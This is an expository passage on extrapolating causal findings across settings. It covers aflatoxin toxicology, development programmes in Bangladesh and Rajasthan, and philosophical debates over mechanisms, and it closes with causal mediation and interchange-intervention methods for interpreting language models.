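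Comparing phase I alone would have wrongly suggested that mice were more vulnerable than rats or humans. In one experiment that Eaton and colleagues describe, mouse liver extracts produced the epoxide nearly twice as fast as rat extracts and about five times as fast as human ones.

Mice resist aflatoxin-induced cancer because of phase II metabolism. A 1999 review by Hengstler and colleagues, which Steel draws on in a passage quoted by Trott, found that mice detoxify aflatoxin extremely effectively, while rats and humans do not. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the same explanation in *Aflatoxin B1*, writing that mouse liver cells attach glutathione to aflatoxin's epoxide efficiently but human liver cells have only a limited capacity to do so.

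| | Mice | Rats | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of producing the epoxide (human liver = 1) | About 5 | About 3 | 1 |
| Detoxification in phase II | Very effective | Much less effective | Much less effective |
| Liver tumours in experiments | None in adult Swiss mice | Yes | No experiment possible |

Toxicologists had suspected metabolism for decades, but not every metabolic difference matters. *A Comparative Study on Aflatoxin B1 Metabolism in Mice and Rats* (Steyn, Pitout and Purchase, 1971) found that mice turned aflatoxin into three compounds that rats did not produce. The paper discussed this difference as a possible reason for the mice's resistance, but its results suggested that the three compounds were not part of a major metabolic pathway.

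Researchers could also compare later stages. Epoxide that escapes detoxification binds to guanine, one of the four bases of DNA, and forms an adduct. If the cell does not repair the damage properly, a mutation results. Steel reports that the same type of mutation appeared in living rats, in bacteria and in human cells in the laboratory. It also appeared in activated cancer genes of rats exposed to aflatoxin, but not in those of unexposed rats. He concluded that the rat was a better model for humans than the mouse.

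### Checking the case against toxicology

Toxicologists support Steel's main comparison but not all of its details. He writes that phase I proceeds similarly in the three species, but rat liver extracts produced the epoxide about three times as fast as human ones. Rats and humans also seem to rely on different enzymes. Eaton and colleagues conclude that at the low concentrations found in food, an enzyme called CYP1A2 produces most of the epoxide in human livers, whereas the rat version of that enzyme contributes little. This early difference does not undermine the extrapolation, because both species end up with the same epoxide.

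Steel's evidence on DNA adducts is weaker. According to Trott, it suggested that rats form fewer adducts than humans, so the effect in rats might set a lower limit for the effect in humans. But Trott noted that this evidence compared living rats with human cells in a dish. Yu and colleagues report the opposite ranking for cultured liver cells, in which rat cells formed the most adducts. Yet they describe rats as only moderately susceptible to aflatoxin and humans as highly susceptible. Adduct counts therefore do not support the lower limit, and they seem to predict cancer risk poorly.

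Human studies have since confirmed that aflatoxin causes liver cancer. Khosrowi cites a 1993 monograph from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) that covers studies in which people exposed to aflatoxin had more liver cancer, even after researchers accounted for hepatitis B. IARC now classes aflatoxin B1 in Group 1, its category for substances that cause cancer in humans.

The tumours provide further evidence. Yu and colleagues report that in regions of high exposure, liver tumours very often have a particular mutation in TP53, a gene that normally helps to stop damaged cells from multiplying. The mutation replaces a guanine with a thymine, which is the change that the adducts tend to produce. Hepatitis B alone would not readily explain this pattern. However, some tumours linked to aflatoxin lack the mutation, so the disease must also arise in other ways.

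Extrapolating from rats therefore led to the right conclusion, but this was not a strict test of Steel's method. The review he relied on appeared six years after the IARC monograph, so the comparison supported a conclusion that researchers had already reached from human data. The rat studies also could not show how large the effect would be in humans, because laboratory rats do not carry hepatitis B, and people exposed to both aflatoxin and the virus have a far higher risk than people exposed to only one.

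### Can knowledge of the target make the study redundant?

Khosrowi notes that Reiss, in a 2010 review of *Across the Boundaries*, questioned whether the aflatoxin comparison had escaped the circle. *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (Khosrowi 2021) raises a more general version of this worry, which it calls the extrapolator's bind. The study can lose value before researchers know everything about the target, because each further fact they learn there can make the study matter a little less.

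On his account, an extrapolation combines the effect measured in the study with assumptions about how the two populations are related. Background knowledge and further evidence, much of it from the target, support these assumptions. The extrapolation succeeds if it meets four conditions:

- Informativeness: the conclusion answers the question that researchers wanted to answer.
- Justification: the evidence and assumptions support it strongly enough.
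- Accuracy: it turns out to be close enough to the truth.
- Relevance: the study's result still makes enough difference to it.

A study can change either the conclusion or how confident researchers should be in it. According to Khosrowi, a more precise conclusion requires more knowledge of the target, which leaves less for the study to contribute. He considers Bareinboim and Pearl's transport method the most ambitious approach and also the most demanding. Researchers who know enough to draw one causal diagram for both populations may often know enough to work out the effect in the target without the study.

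The school board's prediction for the district with malaria shows where this criticism applies. If the original lottery had found that anaemia made no difference, and that 30% of children passed with tablets and 20% without, the same blood tests would have led to a prediction of 0.10 instead of 0.18. The study was therefore still relevant.

But the prediction also assumes that the lottery's pass rates hold in the new district. The board could check part of this assumption from the exam results of children without tablets. To check the rest, it would have to hand out tablets and wait for the exam results, and by then it would have measured the effect directly. Khosrowi's objection is sound for this assumption, though not for the calculation as a whole.

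Steel has a similar reply about aflatoxin. Human cells in a dish can show adducts and mutations, but they do not develop liver tumours. Toxicologists knew that phase II was decisive because they had compared rats with mice. If mice had developed tumours despite detoxifying aflatoxin efficiently, the similarity between humans and rats in phase II would have been much weaker evidence about human cancer. Researchers therefore learned from the animal experiments which human facts to look for and how to interpret them.

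### When nobody has tried the treatment in the target

Khosrowi's 2019 paper raises a harder problem for public policy. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and developed the disease, and researchers wanted to know whether the poison had caused it. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation. Officials usually need predictive extrapolation, because they are considering a policy that nobody in their district has experienced.

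His example is a programme that hands out free insecticide-treated bed nets. The nets reduce malaria only if people hang them up properly, and in some places people use them for fishing instead. Where no one has handed out nets, existing data cannot show whether people would use them properly or whether the nets would reduce infections. Officials could hand out some nets to find out, but that would be the experiment they had hoped to avoid.

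Khosrowi suggests some partial ways around this. Researchers could test the insecticide on mosquitoes from the district. They could also ask residents what they would do with free nets, although people may misjudge their own behaviour or answer strategically. Such evidence can show an important difference without measuring the effect, so the original study remains useful. Khosrowi accepts that Steel's method can escape the circle in many cases, but perhaps not all.

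Even if every link exists in the target, its strength may differ. Khosrowi writes the effect of a treatment as b + g × W, where W is a moderator. In his schooling example, the moderator is extra teaching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 1 and g is 2 in the study. In a district where W is 0.5, schooling should have an effect of 2. But if classmates there look down on pupils who need extra teaching, g might be −1, and the effect would be only 0.5. Comparative process tracing does not supply these numbers.

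A policy can also change the mechanism after researchers have compared it. Trott recounts one of Steel's examples, an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone benefited. But landowners had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines instead of hiring poorer neighbours, who earned less as a result. Customs that had kept workers loyal to rich farmers, such as feasts and bonuses, also declined. An accurate description of the village before the project would not have been enough to predict the project's later effects.

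### Reiss's proposal to start with the target

Reiss would have researchers begin with a hypothesis about the target population, such as "aflatoxin causes liver cancer in humans", then ask what they should observe if it were true and which observations would rule out other explanations. He would stop asking whether a result carries over. In his view, that question encourages researchers to establish a claim about some other population first, merely because they can run experiments on it.

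He also objects that process tracing demands too much. Biologists often accept that a cause has an effect long before they understand the mechanism, and social mechanisms are even harder to learn.

He supports his proposal with a calculation. Let q be the probability that an animal study is right about the animals, r the reliability of the step from animals to humans, and p the reliability of the best direct study of humans. Extrapolation is the better choice only if r × q exceeds p. If r is 0.85 and p is 0.7, q must be above 0.82.

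But researchers can use both kinds of evidence. Suppose they initially give a hypothesis a probability of 0.5, and either the human study or the animal study alone would raise it to 0.7. If the two studies are independent, together they raise it to about 0.84. An extrapolation can therefore be worth having even if it is less reliable than a direct study.

Reiss still sees a use for animal evidence. He gives the example of vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical that caused a very rare liver tumour in rats and mice. Doctors later found the same tumour in exposed people, and it is so rare that other causes could hardly explain the cases. Researchers knew what to look for from the animal studies, but the evidence came from the human cases. The TP53 mutation plays a similar role for aflatoxin.

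Animal tests can also count as evidence in Reiss's framework. He relies on a generalisation from IARC that every known human carcinogen adequately tested in animals has caused cancer in at least one species. If aflatoxin is a human carcinogen, it should therefore cause tumours in some animal, as it does in rats and trout, and the healthy mice are not evidence against the claim. This avoids comparing mechanisms, but the evidence may be weak. If half of all substances that do not cause cancer in humans still cause tumours in some species, a positive test only doubles the odds that a substance is a human carcinogen. Reiss accepts that such a test does not by itself justify a conclusion about humans.

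Comparing mechanisms can strengthen animal evidence, and IARC's rules allow for this. The agency may class a substance as probably carcinogenic despite inadequate human evidence if there is sufficient evidence in animals and strong evidence that the mechanism also operates in humans. This is very close to Steel's inference. Reiss acknowledges the rule but finds that the agency has rarely upgraded a substance on the basis of animal evidence. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* supports Steel on the general point. It compares four strategies, using research on statins and clogged arteries, and argues that extrapolation becomes more reliable the more directly researchers establish that the mechanisms are similar.

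Other philosophers see less of a conflict. In *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2010), Guala calls Steel's account the best available, but regards it as a more detailed form of reasoning by analogy and suggests that some extrapolations may not need it. Russo similarly observes that doctors apply the results of drug trials to other patients without comparing mechanisms.

Reiss's approach fits the history of aflatoxin better, because by 1993 researchers already had direct evidence from people who had eaten it. If nobody has swallowed a new chemical, there are no human cases to study, but toxicologists can still compare how human liver cells and those of several animals process it. Following Reiss's advice to look for evidence about the target would then lead them to much the same experiments as Steel's method.

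## Conditions that a known mechanism still needs

A mechanism that two settings share may work in only one of them, because each step usually depends on other conditions. For instance, iron tablets relieve anaemia only in children who swallow and absorb them. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2012) calls these conditions support factors in *Will This Policy Work for You?*. A support factor is an extreme kind of moderator, since the treatment has no effect without it.

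Cartwright writes the outcome for each person as

Y = a + bX + W

where X is the treatment, a is a baseline, W is the contribution of causes that act separately from the treatment, and b is how much a unit of treatment adds for that person. A randomised trial measures the average of b. Researchers often treat b as a fixed number, but it depends on which support factors the person has. Barring coincidence, the average carries over only if every combination of support factors is as common in the target as in the study.

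Comparing the factors one at a time is therefore not enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that free books add 10 points to a child's test score if she has both an adult to help her and a quiet place to read, and otherwise add nothing. In two towns, 60% of children have a helpful adult and 60% have a quiet place. In the first town these are the same children, so the books add 6 points on average. In the second, only 20% of children have both, so the books add 2 points on average. A survey that measured each factor separately would show no difference between the towns.

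Cartwright adds that officials shouldn't even try to reproduce the study's mix of conditions. The study probably included people for whom the treatment did little or did harm, so it makes more sense to look for the combinations of conditions in which the treatment helps most.

Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, recommend finding the factors by asking how and why the treatment worked where it did. In their example, California cut school class sizes after smaller classes had succeeded in Tennessee. Smaller classes need more teachers and rooms, and California did not have enough adequate ones.

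### From Tamil Nadu to Bangladesh

Cartwright's main case is a nutrition project that the World Bank funded in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. It covered rural areas with about 9 million people. The project weighed young children every month, fed those who needed it and taught mothers about nutrition. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) reports that severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. The Bank's evaluators credited between half and three-quarters of the decline in malnutrition to this project and other nutrition programmes in the same areas.

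In 1995 a similar project began in Bangladesh. According to *Warranting the use of causal claims* (2012), the Bank based it on the Tamil Nadu design and made little effort to adapt it. Village women weighed infants and plotted their growth on charts. Children who were growing too slowly received extra food, and their mothers received advice. According to White (2009), in *Theory-Based Impact Evaluation*, the planners expected most of the benefit to come from the advice. They blamed malnutrition on ignorance more than poverty, because even the richest fifth of families had malnourished children and some people believed that women should eat less during pregnancy.

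The project's own records showed large falls in malnutrition, and about halfway through, before any evaluation, the Bank decided to expand it. But after six years, the charity Save the Children found malnutrition equally common in areas with and without the project. *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?*, by the Bank's evaluation department, compared project areas with similar households in a national survey. White reports that this evaluation found no significant effect on children's nutrition overall, though the most malnourished did benefit. Children's growth had been improving nationwide because rice yields and incomes had risen and rice had become cheaper.

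White, who took part in the evaluation, goes through the steps by which the project should have worked:

| Step | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|
| Mothers bring their children to be weighed | About 90% of eligible women did |
| Workers admit the right children | Most workers could not tell from sample growth charts which children to admit |
| The food adds to what the child eats | Some of it replaced ordinary meals, and some went to other people |
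| Mothers learn better practices | They did |
| Mothers act on what they have learned | Many did not |

One reason for the last failure was that mothers often did not control the family's food. In rural Bangladesh, men do the shopping, and a sizeable minority of young mothers live with a mother-in-law who is in charge of the other women. Members of one focus group said they might follow the advice once their mothers-in-law had died.

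Cartwright concludes that the planners relied on too specific a principle, that children eat better if a project teaches their mothers and supplies food. She proposes a more general principle, that knowledge about nutrition helps a child if the people who have it give the child extra food, control what the household buys and how it shares food, and put the child's interests first. This principle could hold in both places even though the project worked in only one, because mothers in Bangladesh often did not have that control. It also suggests the remedy White recommended, which was to advise husbands and mothers-in-law as well.

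### What remains disputed about the case

The Bank's nutrition staff did not accept that the project had failed, and in 2006 they were still presenting it as a success. The Bank had meanwhile launched a national programme on the same model. White reports that the national programme was foundering three years later and closed early, which supports the evaluators' conclusion.

There is less agreement about which step mattered most. *Assessing interventions to improve child nutrition* (White and Masset, 2007) attributes the gap between what women knew and what they did to a lack of resources, including time. White's later paper attributes it to both poverty and mothers-in-law. These explanations call for different remedies, because advising mothers-in-law would not help families afford food. Neither explanation accounts for the misreading of growth charts, which led to food going to children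 who did not need it and would have weakened the project even if every mother had run her own household.

The comparison with India is also less reliable than it looks. Cartwright calls the Tamil Nadu project an uncontroversial success, but White says that no study of it meets modern standards of rigour. Her explanation also assumes that mothers in Tamil Nadu had the control that mothers in Bangladesh lacked, but she does not compare households in the two places. There is good evidence that household authority was an obstacle in Bangladesh, but weaker evidence that it explains why the two projects had different results.

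Howick and colleagues object that knowing about the obstacle might not have helped. Husbands and mothers-in-law might have become resentful and abusive if the Bank had delivered food directly and only to mothers. This scenario is hypothetical, and a later project in Bangladesh by the charity CARE gives some reason to doubt that such efforts must backfire. The project addressed inequality between women and men along with poverty, poor sanitation and nutrition. *Admissible evidence in the court of development evaluation* estimates that it reduced stunting among children aged 6 to 24 months by about 4.5 percentage points a year. Because the project did all of this at once, the estimate doesn't show how much the work on inequality contributed.

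### Separating local conditions from general behaviour

Economists who run trials in poor countries have developed a practical way to look for such obstacles in advance. Bates and Glennerster (2017), in *The Generalizability Puzzle*, divide the question of whether a programme will work elsewhere into four:

1. By what steps is the programme supposed to work?
2. Do the local conditions for those steps hold?
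3. How strong is the evidence that people in general respond in the required way?
4. Can local organisations carry the programme out?

They apply this to a trial in Rajasthan, India. J-PAL's *Generalizability and Using Evidence in Program Design* (2024), a set of training slides, still uses the trial as its case study. A charity held monthly vaccination camps with a nurse reliably present. In some places it also gave parents a kilogram of lentils at each visit and a set of plates when a child had received every vaccine. Where the camps offered these gifts, 39% of children completed the schedule, compared with 6% in communities without camps or gifts.

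Even without gifts, 78% of children received at least one vaccine. Most parents could therefore reach a clinic and had no strong objection to vaccination, but they did not keep going back. For this programme, a similar place is one where many children start the vaccination schedule but few finish it, regardless of the place's income or distance from Rajasthan. Bates and Glennerster found this pattern in Sierra Leone, Karachi in Pakistan, and Haryana in India.

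Evidence from other programmes helps answer the third question. Only one rigorous trial had tested gifts for vaccination, but more than half a dozen had found that small price cuts sharply raise demand for preventive health, across six products and five countries. A gift works like a price cut because it offsets the cost of the journey. The gift has to suit the place, since people elsewhere may not want lentils.

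J-PAL, the research centre where Bates and Glennerster worked, used the same method when it advised against copying a programme from Kenya in Rwanda. In the Kenyan trial, pupils learned that older men were more likely to have HIV, and the number of teenage girls who became pregnant by older men fell by more than 60%, probably because the girls had not known this before. A two-week survey in Rwanda found that most girls there already knew it. The survey also found that pupils greatly overestimated the overall risk. In Rwanda, 1.7% of men aged 25 to 29 had HIV, compared with 28% in the Kenyan district, but 42% of the Rwandan pupils thought that more than a fifth of men in their twenties had it. Accurate figures might therefore have made unprotected sex seem safer. Bates and Glennerster acknowledge that the programme could still have worked in Rwanda, since nobody knows exactly why it worked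 in Kenya.

They keep the fourth question apart from the others. They write that if clinics in Sierra Leone could not distribute food, that would not show that parents there respond differently to incentives. This is true, but a health ministry needs to know whether the whole programme will work. Misreading the growth charts in Bangladesh was a failure of this fourth kind, and it did as much to keep food from the right children as a difference in behaviour could have.

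### When the treatment changes the mechanism

Checking local conditions beforehand does not help if the treatment then changes them. Steel calls such a treatment a structure-altering intervention. His example is an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that first raised and then lowered poor labourers' earnings. In causal-diagram terms, changing the treatment also changed the equations for other variables.

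Suppose, using invented figures, that each rice harvest took 1,000 days of paid work. Someone with perfect records of the village would have predicted that a second crop would raise this to 2,000 days a year. But the landowners rented machines to harvest faster. If each machine harvest took 300 days of work, the yearly total would have fallen to 600. No one could have learned this from the old records, because landowners with one crop had less reason to hurry.

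A short pilot study might also have missed the harm, which was hard to reverse once it was clear. The anthropologist James Scott records in *Weapons of the Weak* that the poor tried to stop the machines and failed. Trott quotes Steel's description of their other losses, including tenancy agreements that made allowances for bad harvests.

Cartwright notes that Chicago School economists made a general argument of this kind against government intervention. Governments rely on regularities that arise from people's preferences, habits and technology, and a policy that exploits a regularity may change what produces it.

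With hindsight, a researcher could add the machines to the causal diagram as another mediator. The landowners may have followed the same rule throughout, harvesting in the cheapest way that was fast enough, and an equation for that rule would have given the right prediction. Whether a treatment changes a mechanism or only reveals an unknown part of it depends partly on how fully researchers have described the mechanism. In either case, they need to ask how people will respond once the treatment has changed what is cheap, urgent or profitable.

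### Is evidence of mechanisms indispensable?

Some philosophers, including Brendan Clarke, Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, hold that reliably extrapolating an effect requires evidence of mechanisms. *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation* (Pérez-González and Iranzo, 2021) sets out the reasoning behind this view. Statistical evidence can measure a treatment's net effect, but it has difficulty ruling out confounding and does not show whether the target has the mechanism that produced the effect. Evidence of mechanisms can show whether the target has it, but cannot rule out another process that cancels the effect. Each kind of evidence makes up for the other's weakness, so an extrapolation needs both.

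Pérez-González and Iranzo reply that researchers can often do without the second kind. Drugs for high blood pressure work differently in different ethnic groups, and knowledge of mechanisms led researchers to test each group separately. But the test results supported the conclusions, and researchers could have chosen the same groups using a doctor's rule of thumb. Marchionni and Reijula (2018), in *What is mechanistic evidence, and why do we need it*, give a simpler counterexample. If a policy worked in every one of a wide range of places, we would have good reason to expect it to work in the next, even if nobody knew how.

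These replies show that evidence of mechanisms is not strictly necessary. They matter less in practice, because researchers seldom have that many trials. The housing-voucher experiment and the small-loan study, for example, covered too few places to show which differences mattered.

Marchionni and Reijula also reject the division into two kinds of evidence. In their view, evidence of a mechanism is information about which factors affect which others along the causal path, and researchers can get it by any method, including randomised trials. Their example is the theory in criminology that broken windows and other signs of minor crime encourage serious crime. One experiment could randomly assign stricter policing of minor offences to some neighbourhoods. Another could randomly vary the visible signs of disorder. Both would produce statistics, but the second would test a step in the mechanism.

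On this account a detail of the mechanism is worth knowing if it helps to show when the effect will hold. Marchionni and Reijula illustrate this with retirement saving. People tend to keep whatever savings plan their employer enrols them in, and psychologists have proposed several reasons:

- Choosing takes effort. The effect may then be weaker among people who have plenty of time to decide, and may fade as they learn what they prefer.
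- People take the default plan as a recommendation. The effect then depends on whether they trust whoever set it.
- People dislike losses and see any lower level of saving as a loss. The effect then depends on what they compare the plan with.

An official who knows which reason applies knows what to check elsewhere. The bank that holds the savings is also part of the causal process, but which bank it is probably makes no difference.

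This view weakens Pérez-González and Iranzo's argument that statistical evidence can hardly fill gaps in our knowledge of mechanisms because, by definition, it concerns only whether the effect varies with the cause. A trial can also provide statistics about a step of the mechanism, as it does when it measures anaemia as well as exam results.

### Three reasons for distrust

Howick and colleagues accept that mechanisms sometimes help, but they think researchers overrate them. Their first reason is that knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete. Their examples include the arrhythmia trial and thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. The same doubt applies to Steel's method of checking only a bottleneck, because researchers may not know of a path around it.

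Their second reason is that scientists learn about many mechanisms in controlled laboratory experiments, whose results may not hold elsewhere. The herbal remedy St John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that break down many drugs and steroids in the laboratory. But a clinical study suggested that it did not lower patients' levels of certain steroid hormones, presumably because the body compensated. This objection applies more to enzymes than to household shopping, which researchers can observe where it happens.

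The third is that mechanisms can behave paradoxically. Drugs for epilepsy sometimes cause seizures, and antidepressants sometimes worsen depression. Howick and colleagues argue that saying some undiscovered part of the mechanism must explain these cases assumes the body is deterministic. Whether or not it is, a doctor can't tell from the known mechanism which patients will react badly.

They also argue that Steel has not escaped the extrapolator's circle, but they describe cases in which mechanisms guide treatment. Aspirin helps patients whose stroke came from a blocked artery and may harm those whose stroke came from a burst one, and a brain scan shows which kind a patient has had. The drug benoxaprofen did well in trials on people aged 18 to 65, then killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks it down, and liver function declines in frail old people, so doctors had reason to suspect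 the risk before anyone died.

### Better as a warning than as support?

Pérez-González and Iranzo consider evidence of mechanisms trustworthy when it counts against an extrapolation but questionable when it supports one. A single relevant difference is enough to undermine an extrapolation, and researchers can find one without knowing the whole mechanism. To support an extrapolation, they would have to compare most of the mechanism's stages and rule out unknown processes in the target. For example, exercise makes soldiers on fixed rations lose weight, but people who choose their own meals may eat more when they exercise.

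Past cases partly fit this pattern. Pérez-González and Iranzo list several successful extrapolations from animals, including aflatoxin, but they report that Steel found none in the social sciences. Bates and Glennerster describe a possible social-science case. Trials in Kenya and India had shown that children who had fallen behind learned more when teaching matched their level. These results helped persuade researchers to try tutoring struggling high-school boys in pairs in Chicago, and the boys' maths scores then improved greatly. However, the researchers also had evidence from intensive tutoring in Texas, so the mechanism was not their only reason for expecting success.

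The asymmetry is clearest when a treatment works through a single path. Suppose the path has five links, each with an independent 90% chance of working in the target setting. The chance that all five work is 0.9⁵, or 59%. That chance rises to 73% if researchers confirm that two of the links work, but falls to zero if they find that one doesn't.

A second path makes the warning much weaker. If another, independent path has a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one path works starts at about 80%. Confirming two links of the first path raises it to 86%, and finding a broken link in that path lowers it only to 50%. The broken link still changes the estimate more than the two confirmed links do, but it no longer rules out the effect.

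Pérez-González and Iranzo argue that other processes would rarely rescue an extrapolation, because they would have to compensate exactly for the difference. This is right if the claim is that the effect has the same size, but a claim that the treatment helps doesn't require exact compensation. In the district where malaria prevents iron from relieving anaemia, the tablets still raise the pass rate by 0.10 through attendance. Attendance would have to contribute 0.34 to match the original effect, but any positive contribution keeps the effect positive.

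They also hold that the original claim would hardly carry over even if researchers knew the difference in detail. That is true of the 0.34 figure, but where the tablets relieved anaemia in fewer children, the school board could still use the lottery's results to predict the smaller effect. Once researchers have measured a difference, they can sometimes correct for it and still extrapolate.

Claims about direction need less support, too. If tablets add 0.24 to the pass rate by relieving anaemia, a hidden harm would have to lower the rate by more than 0.24 to reverse the effect. Such harms are possible and may exist only in the target setting. Cartwright gives the hypothetical case of British social workers who press fathers to attend parenting classes. In some communities the fathers would learn to care for their children better, but in others they might feel publicly humiliated and become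 violent. To rule this out, the social workers would have to know how fathers in the target community regard the classes, which they could not learn from successes elsewhere.

The Bangladesh project was meant to work through advice and food, but neither worked fully. Someone who knew in advance that many mothers did not control the household's food could have warned that the project might achieve little on average. But they would have been wrong to conclude that no child would benefit, because the most malnourished children did.

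## Finding mediators inside a neural network

When studying people, researchers can seldom observe every step of a mechanism, and changing one step usually disturbs others. In an artificial neural network, they can read every intermediate quantity and set any of them to a chosen value. This access solves the hardest problem of mediation analysis but creates others.

A language model predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one token's list to another's, and a block of neurons processes each list separately. Both add their results to the lists. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the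 way are its activations. A neuron's activation is a single number for each token, and a layer's activation is a list of numbers for each token.

As in medicine, identifying the mediator helps predict whether an effect will hold in new settings. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that refuses a request. An internal concept of toxicity may have mediated the refusal, or only a superficial cue such as the mention of a particular demographic group. The model is much more likely to behave safely on new requests if the mediator was the concept of toxicity.

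### Text as the treatment

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought the method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. The treatment is a change to the text, the mediator is a neuron or attention head, and the outcome is the model's prediction. In one example, the text is "The nurse said that", and GPT-2 gives "he" a 3.1% probability of coming next and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Vig and colleagues measure effects as proportional changes, so the total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93.

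To find the indirect effect through a neuron, researchers leave "nurse" in the sentence but set the neuron to the value it takes when the sentence contains "man". To find the direct effect, they put "man" in the sentence and hold the neuron at its "nurse" value. Because they can rerun the same network, the second calculation gives them Y(1, M(0)), which nobody can observe in a child. They therefore don't need the cross-world assumption, and they can compute natural effects for a single sentence as well as on average, though the average depends on which sentences they choose. Hidden common causes are not a problem either, because the researchers set the mediator themselves.

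Direct and indirect effects defined this way need not add up to the total effect, because both are measured from the "nurse" sentence. In GPT-2 they nearly did, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the network is far from linear. The effects were also concentrated in a small part of the network. In a related test of whom a pronoun refers to, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all of them. An untrained copy of the model did not show this concentration.

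Many researchers followed, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how they went on to trace circuits, groups of connected components that perform a task together. By mid-2024, others were extracting learned features from models with billions of parameters.

### An interchange intervention, step by step

One much-studied task is completing a text with the right person's name. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Juana and Kristi find a mango at a bar, and the text ends "Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". A model could find it by noting whether the giver was named first or second and then choosing the other person.

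To look for a component that carries this information, researchers need a second sentence in which the order is reversed, such as "Tom and Anna found a key in the yard. Tom gave it to". An interchange intervention then has three steps:

1. Run the model on the sentence about Tom and Anna, and record the component's activation.
2. Run the model on the sentence about Juana and Kristi, but overwrite the component's activation with the recorded one.
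3. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and read the answer.

If the component carries the order, the model should now answer "Kristi", the second-named person. If it carries the name of the recipient, the answer should be "Anna". If the answer is still "Juana", the component doesn't matter for this task, or other components have compensated for the change.

This is stronger evidence than a probe provides. A probe is a separate program that researchers train to read information from activations. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information. Similarly, a probe may read information that the network doesn't use and that only correlates with the answer, as eyelid colour does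 with exam results.

### What can serve as the mediator

In a trial, the mediator is usually something that doctors or teachers already have a name for. In a network, researchers have to choose the unit. Mueller and colleagues compare the main options:

| Mediator | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | There are few to test | It carries many kinds of information at once |
| Neuron | Researchers can test each in turn | It often responds to several unrelated things |
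| Attention head | It shows how information moves between words | It usually serves several purposes |
| Direction or subspace | It can capture information spread over many neurons | There are infinitely many, so researchers need a search method |

A direction is a weighted sum of activations, d = αa₁ + βa₂ + …, and a subspace combines several directions. A learned feature is a direction that a second network finds without researchers specifying what it should represent. This second network is usually a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large collection. People often find these features easier to interpret than neurons, but Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, found the features no better than neurons for locating the variables that a task depends on. The best method was distributed alignment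 search, which looks for a variable that researchers specify in advance.

### Causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

The specified variable is part of a simple algorithm that might describe what the network does. In the naming task, the algorithm first computes whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Causal abstraction is the theory of when such a description is correct.

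*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets out the formal version. An alignment gives each of the algorithm's variables its own block of the network's activations, with some activations possibly left over, and a rule for translating the block's values into values of the variable. Let τ be the complete translation, and let ω(i) be the change to the algorithm that corresponds to a change i in the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every such change,

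τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

In other words, changing the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then changing the algorithm.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for the right subspace. In the notation of Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, the rows of a matrix Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. For a base sentence and a source sentence with activations r(base) and r(source), the intervention is

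r(new) = (I − QᵀQ) r(base) + QᵀQ r(source)

where I is the identity matrix. The formula takes the part of the activation inside the subspace from the source and everything else from the base. Suppose there are two neurons and a single direction, (0.6, 0.8). If the base activation is (5, 0) and the source activation is (0, 10), their values along this direction are 3 and 8. The new activation is (8, 4), which has the value 8 along the direction and is otherwise unchanged. Both neurons change, though the intervention has swapped only one quantity.

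DAS adjusts Q step by step to minimise

loss = average of −log p(y* | base sentence, r(new))

where y* is the answer that the algorithm gives after the same swap. Researchers then test the result on new pairs of sentences. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network's answer equals y*.

Even an accuracy of 100% doesn't establish what the mediator is. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, found a perfect alignment for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "puppy" entails "dog". But the aligned subspace could be split into parts that recorded which words were present. A later version of DAS, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how large the subspace should be.

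### Activations that never occur naturally

Many experiments set a component to zero and check whether the answer changes. Yavuz (2026) shows in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* that this test can be misleading. He gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, two-choice questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons for each question. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The effect also carried over to ten new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from other capital questions, the preference barely changed, because the neurons had nearly the same values on every question. They therefore could not carry information about a particular city.

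These neurons were support factors, not mediators. The model needed them to answer, but their activations did not depend on the question. Zero was also far outside their normal range, since their activations had a typical size of 2.5 and usually varied by only about 0.1.

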